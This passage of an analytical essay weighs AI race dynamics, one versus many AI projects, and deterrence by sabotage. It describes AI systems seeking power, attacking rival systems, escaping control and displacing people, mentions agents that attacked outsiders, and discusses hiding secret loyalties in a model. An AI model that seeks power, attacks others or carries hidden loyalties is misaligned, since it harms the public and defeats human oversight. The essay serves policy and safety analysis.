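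Rivals' support for the plan doesn't prove that they share Amodei's fears either. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the September essay, but a developer that is behind gains time if the leader slows down. A frightened company, a comfortable leader and a struggling follower could all sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, for different reasons. A company's motives are therefore hard to infer from its calls for regulation, and what it gives up before any rule exists is better evidence.

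### What kind of race is this?

Companies can hold back by keeping a finished model off the market or by delaying a training run. Withholding a model loses customers but need not slow research, because the company can keep using the model internally. Delaying a training run slows research but loses no customers at first. A race for a single prize should therefore lead companies to protect their research, while a fight for market share should lead them to protect their sales.

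| Restraint | Slows the company's own research? | Costs it sales? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds its Mythos model, February to June | Not necessarily | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation, September | Yes | Probably later |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | Partly | Probably later |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly | Hardly |

Amodei said in October that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Tech Trenches reports. A company interested only in this year's market share would have been reluctant to do that. But Anthropic kept selling during its later delay, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A business that depends on customers and investors would prefer to slow down this way, with the delay affecting a future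 product while the current ones arrive in time for the share sale.

In a single-winner race between two evenly matched developers, one that lost six weeks would be certain to lose. A leader more than six weeks ahead could delay that long and keep its lead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows the size of its lead uses it to improve safety. Anthropic's delay is therefore compatible with a single-winner race if the company thinks it is comfortably ahead. It is also compatible with a contest as mild as Gan's, where a six-week delay would reduce the chance of winning for one of three evenly matched developers by only about two percentage points.

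OpenAI's pause is harder to reconcile with a race in which any small lead decides everything, because at least one rival was about level with it. OpenAI didn't say in its statement how long the pause lasted. Its agents had recently attacked outsiders, so it probably also had legal and commercial reasons to stop and repair them. The pause may therefore reveal more about how much an accident can hurt a company than about the value of winning.

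A single-winner model also leaves out competition for staff. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. This works only if rivals expect to be in business long enough for reputation to matter. Amodei admits a drawback, since a company has most influence when it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers speeding up the field for more influence a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions fall well short of what is needed.

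Governments talk about AI in terms that best fit a single-winner race. Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", while Altman and Brockman reject a race with a "sole winner" and say they want many companies to succeed. A company facing antitrust suits would say this whether or not it believed it. Still, the difference between Washington and the companies is roughly what one would expect if governments have much higher enmity than companies do.

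The conditional promises fit both kinds of race. Whether developers are competing for a market or for control of the world, one that holds back alone falls behind, so it will want its rivals to hold back too. The volunteers who answered an Unsafe move with one of their own also made their restraint depend on their rivals' restraint.

Google's conduct also fits both scenarios. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had supported a slower pace and another Google executive had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. A company might do this to take customers from a rival that was holding back, or to build transformative AI first.

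Musk's version of restraint, in which companies continue research at full speed but withhold the results, would best suit a single-winner race. Each developer would lose some sales but no progress, and its rivals would know less about how far ahead it was.

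## Whether one project or several would be safer

How hard a developer races depends partly on what it expects to happen if it doesn't win. Those expectations could be wrong, so it helps to compare the outcomes directly.

Some arguments are about how many AI systems hold power after transformative AI arrives, and others are about how many projects are trying to build it.

### Ten systems, one of them friendly

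In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine AI systems that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. Each system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have about a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the second scenario, because people might survive with only a minority of systems on their side, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

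The argument depends on how many friendly systems it takes to protect people. Suppose ten equally powerful systems survive, and whether one is aligned has no bearing on the others:

| Aligned systems needed to protect people | Chance that at least that many of the ten are aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |

Ten systems are much safer than one if a single aligned system is enough to defend people, but slightly more dangerous if three are needed. A larger population helps only if people need less than a tenth of the systems to be aligned. Among 100 systems, the chance that at least five are aligned is 98%, but the chance that at least 15 are is 7%.

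Shared safety methods would remove much of the benefit of having several systems. If all ten systems relied on one alignment method, together they would have the same 10% chance as a single system.

### Can the first system disable the second?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether several systems would survive at all. The first system starts preparing an attack as soon as it is able to. The second reaches the same stage later, after a lag, and then starts preparing a defence. A finished defence stops any attack, and an attack on an undefended system disables it permanently. The outcome is therefore unipolar if:

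attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the second system arrives 4 units of time after the first and takes 3 more to build a defence, so it is safe from time 7 onward. If an attack takes the first system 6 units, it succeeds before the defence is ready, and the first system rules alone. If an attack takes 8, both systems survive.

The formula omits the time each system needs to become capable of attacking, because that time is the same for both and cancels out. This differs from Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart, where the leader won because progress sped up near the end. Here only the lag matters, because the outcome depends on whether the defence is finished when the attack comes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the speed of progress would matter again if a more capable attacker could break through a finished defence.

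Nobody knows the three times, but the model converts guesses about them into probabilities. In one example, the lag averages 15 units, an attack 30 and a defence 3, with some spread around each, and the chance of a unipolar outcome is 0.3%. With the same spread, cutting the average attack time to 20 raises the chance to 32%, and cutting it to 10 raises it to 97%. In another example, the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days, and the chance is at least 92%. By this reasoning, even the few months that separate today's leading developers could be decisive once an AI could prepare a crippling attack in days.

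However, the second system's owners can start on its defences before it is ready. With a head start of more than 1 unit, they would be safe from the attack that takes 6. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour this kind of preparation, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically, partly because it would also protect people from a hostile AI.

A system that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20%. If other systems would punish a failed attack severely enough to reduce its value to 0, the system would attack only if it thought its chance was above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in nearly every case unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

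Extra rivals make an attack less attractive. A leader with an independent 90% chance of disabling each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of disabling them all, just short of the 60% it needs. A software flaw that all five shared would remove this protection. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks, because a system preparing to attack might be hit first by a leader it didn't know about. That benefit conflicts with agreements to slow down, which work better when developers can see each other's progress.

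The timing model also weakens the argument for coalitions. It assumes that AI systems won't avoid war by bargaining, because each can gain by lying about its strength and a leader could take concessions and attack anyway. But a coalition between people and unaligned systems would protect people only if those systems kept their promises. Aligned systems might trust one another because they share a goal, but on average only one system in ten would be aligned. If AI systems can make binding agreements after all, the unaligned ones could agree to divide the world among themselves and leave people out.

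If AI systems fought each other for years, people could also die as bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a single system might be the smaller risk if lasting conflict is likely enough.

### How competition could push people aside

Even peaceful competition could end badly. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies adopt software that automates management, because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, and within a few years they need hardly any human workers. People enjoy cheap goods while regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too important to daily life to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland,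 water and oxygen that people need.

Critch tells two other versions of the story, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers and one in which banks automate to keep up, and both end the same way. Correcting or closing one company wouldn't help, because the pressure to produce would lead others to take its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing that pressure as well as making each AI safe.

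This might not happen if each AI served its owners well. Keeping people alive would take a tiny fraction of such an economy's output, and a loyal AI would have every reason to provide it. The scenario requires the owners to lose control gradually. A board might tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it, because consultation slows the company down, while wishing that every other company would keep consulting its board. The boards could prevent this by agreeing on limits, so the danger comes from competing without any means of reaching such an agreement.

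Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and states depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. Governments that get most of their income from oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. AI could put every government in a similar position, even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

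Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one country can't easily opt out. If it gave up some of AI's economic benefits to keep people in charge, the strongest economies could be those where people had the least power. Using the state to protect people from the market also has a drawback, because citizens who lived on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes would have lost much of their influence over it.

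*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for all assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could lead to unrest or strict new laws, and either could interrupt progress. An interruption would protect people only if it happened while they still had enough power to change course.

A single ruler wouldn't clearly solve the problem. It could keep people in charge without being overtaken by a rival, but it wouldn't need them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers either. The argument is therefore stronger against unrestrained competition than for a monopoly.

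### One bad system or one good one

More projects also mean more chances that one of them builds a dangerous system. Suppose each project has an independent 80% chance of building a safe system. With three projects, there is a 51% chance that all three systems are safe and a 99% chance that at least one is. So three projects are better than one if one safe system can protect everyone, and worse if one dangerous system can destroy everyone.

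There are good reasons to fear that destruction is easier than defence. People can't restore themselves from a backup, and a hostile AI could release an engineered disease or extort a few officials by threatening their families. Friendly systems might prevent such attacks by controlling who can use large amounts of computing power, but that would in effect centralise AI development after all.

One responsible developer can also make the others safer before any system is that powerful. It could find an alignment method that works and publish it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI systems to seek power. Somebody is more likely to do this if there are several developers, though companies may be reluctant to give a valuable method to competitors. Good examples probably matter more than single failures now, but less once an AI can design weapons that nobody can stop.

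Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome, and they think more projects would make one more likely. But they concede that more projects would also make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AI, or to find and disable such systems in time. They therefore doubt that adding projects makes people safer overall.

### What could go wrong with only one project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI greatly speeds up its own development, the first project to build AGI could in practice become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's leaders would then decide matters that no election or treaty had given them authority over.

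*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes several other dangers of a single project. Running it would be the most valuable job in the world, so ruthless people would fight hardest to get it. A mistaken set of values could become permanent. Fewer people would be trying to catch a deceptive AI, since a single organisation typically spends less on looking for flaws than a whole industry and its users do. Anyone seeking power through theft, sabotage or blackmail could concentrate on one target.

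The strongest objection to a monopoly is that its mistakes may be permanent because, as with any singleton, nobody would be left to correct them. Rivals could not help either if the first serious accident killed everyone, so the objection applies more to the risk of dictatorship than to the risk of an AI escaping control.

### Merging the West's projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, applies these concerns to a more realistic proposal, merging Western AGI projects into one. A merger would remove most of the race among Western developers, although teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow the domestic race and rivals have some incentive to check each other's systems and to look more responsible.

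Merging American developers into one project could either lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Suppose American developers would build AGI in 24 months and Chinese ones in 31, a lead of seven months. Pooling American chips cuts the American time to 20 months. If China carries on as before, the lead grows to 11 months, and the project could spend the extra time on safety. But if China responds by merging its own developers and finishes in 24 months, the lead shrinks to four months, making the race with China closer even though American developers no longer race each other.

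A merger could also slow America down through bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas. China might try to interfere, for example by blockading Taiwan, where companies make most advanced chips. And if a government created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it hard to pause when they were close to building transformative AI, even if they could pause and still stay ahead.

The effect on theft is just as uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to secure and probably more help from the government. If spies had an independent 20% chance of stealing from each of three projects, they would have a 49% chance of stealing from at least one. A merged project would be safer if spies put no more effort into it than into each of the three. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if greater effort raised the spies' chance of success above 49%, merging would make theft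 more likely.

The clearest effect of having a single project would be to concentrate power. The project would work closely with the American government, and no Western rival could match its AI. It would face little pressure to sell its best systems to anyone else, so everyone outside would be weaker by comparison. It could also more easily hide a secret loyalty in its AI, such as a tendency to side with a particular leader during a coup, because fewer independent experts could detect it.

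Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain they are. They put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who thought the risk was 50% might accept a greater danger of dictatorship to end the domestic race. They also think the difference between a well-run and a badly run project matters more than the number of projects, and they suggest some intermediate designs, such as a central project that does only the initial training and safety testing while private companies adapt the models and sell access to them.

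### Threatening to sabotage a winner

States could also try to make sure that nobody wins the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state can't safely ignore a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The paper concludes that states will disable such a project before it succeeds, and that none should try because each state knows this. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

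They describe a series of escalating responses. A state would start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb it. Protecting a project from all this would be very difficult. Building a giant data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

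Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists but that states need to maintain it. They want governments to say clearly which projects they would attack and how, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They intend the standoff to be temporary. It would give states a reason to accept verification, so that they can later develop AI together more safely.

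*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme as precedents for this kind of sabotage. It agrees that such a regime may arise by default, but says that a stable one requires each side to see what the other is building and to be able to stop it. This is hard to achieve because satellites can easily photograph a data centre but not an algorithm that makes its chips ten times as productive.

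*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because it slows both sides, whereas sabotage within a race slows only the victim. But it warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. It also warns that as technology improves, developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and spies, which would leave bombing as the only threat. A state would then have to choose between letting its rival win and starting a war.

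Accidents are another danger. In one of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and promise devastating retaliation for any attack. A monitoring system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. MAIM's lower steps are much less violent, so a false alarm might only damage a training run. The risk is greatest if states automate their responses or skip quickly to the most violent steps.

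For deterrence to work, the risk of sabotage also has to outweigh what a state hopes to gain. Suppose successful domination is worth 90 to a state, sharing power is worth 50, and having its project sabotaged leaves it with 20. The state will try to dominate if it thinks its chance of escaping sabotage is above 43%, so its rivals must be able to stop it at least 57% of the time. If it finds sharing power nearly intolerable and values it at only 25, they must be able to stop it 93% of the time.

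### How fear of sharing power restores the race

The same expectations affect developers long before anyone can dominate anyone else. In the version of the game between A and B where a lone fast developer takes 52 points and leaves 48, both choose to be careful if each fast developer adds 5 points of risk. That calculation assumes that the division of power lasts. Suppose each developer thinks there is some chance, q, that it will break down and that the faster developer will then take all 100 points. If both go at the same speed, each is equally likely to come out on top. A lone fast developer now expects a share of:

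52(1 − q) + 100q = 52 + 48q

Going fast is the better choice when this share exceeds 52.6, which happens when q is above about 1.3%. A developer that is 98% sure of a lasting balance of power (q = 2%) would therefore still race. When racing is more dangerous, a developer can be less sure of that balance and still do better by not racing. If each fast developer adds 20 points of risk, going fast is better only when q is above 22%.

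So developers can behave as if there will be one winner even when they mostly expect several survivors. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model could persuade one developer that the first capable AI will attack the rest, and Critch's stories could persuade another that competition will eventually displace people. Both developers would have an unselfish reason to seek dominance, and each would probably trust itself with that power more than its rivals would. Those rivals would then have more reason to expect an attack, even if the developer only intended to keep everyone safe.

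Fear of a unipolar outcome can have a similar effect. A laggard may hurry only to stay close, as Millidge suggests, but the leader can't easily tell this from an attempt to overtake. Assurances are unlikely to convince the leader, since a state seeking dominance would offer them too.

Practical limits on what a leader can do would be more convincing. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading project to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Rivals would then never be far behind, so finishing second would be less frightening. Better cyber defences would also make second place less frightening, and developers could start building them before they agreed on anything else.
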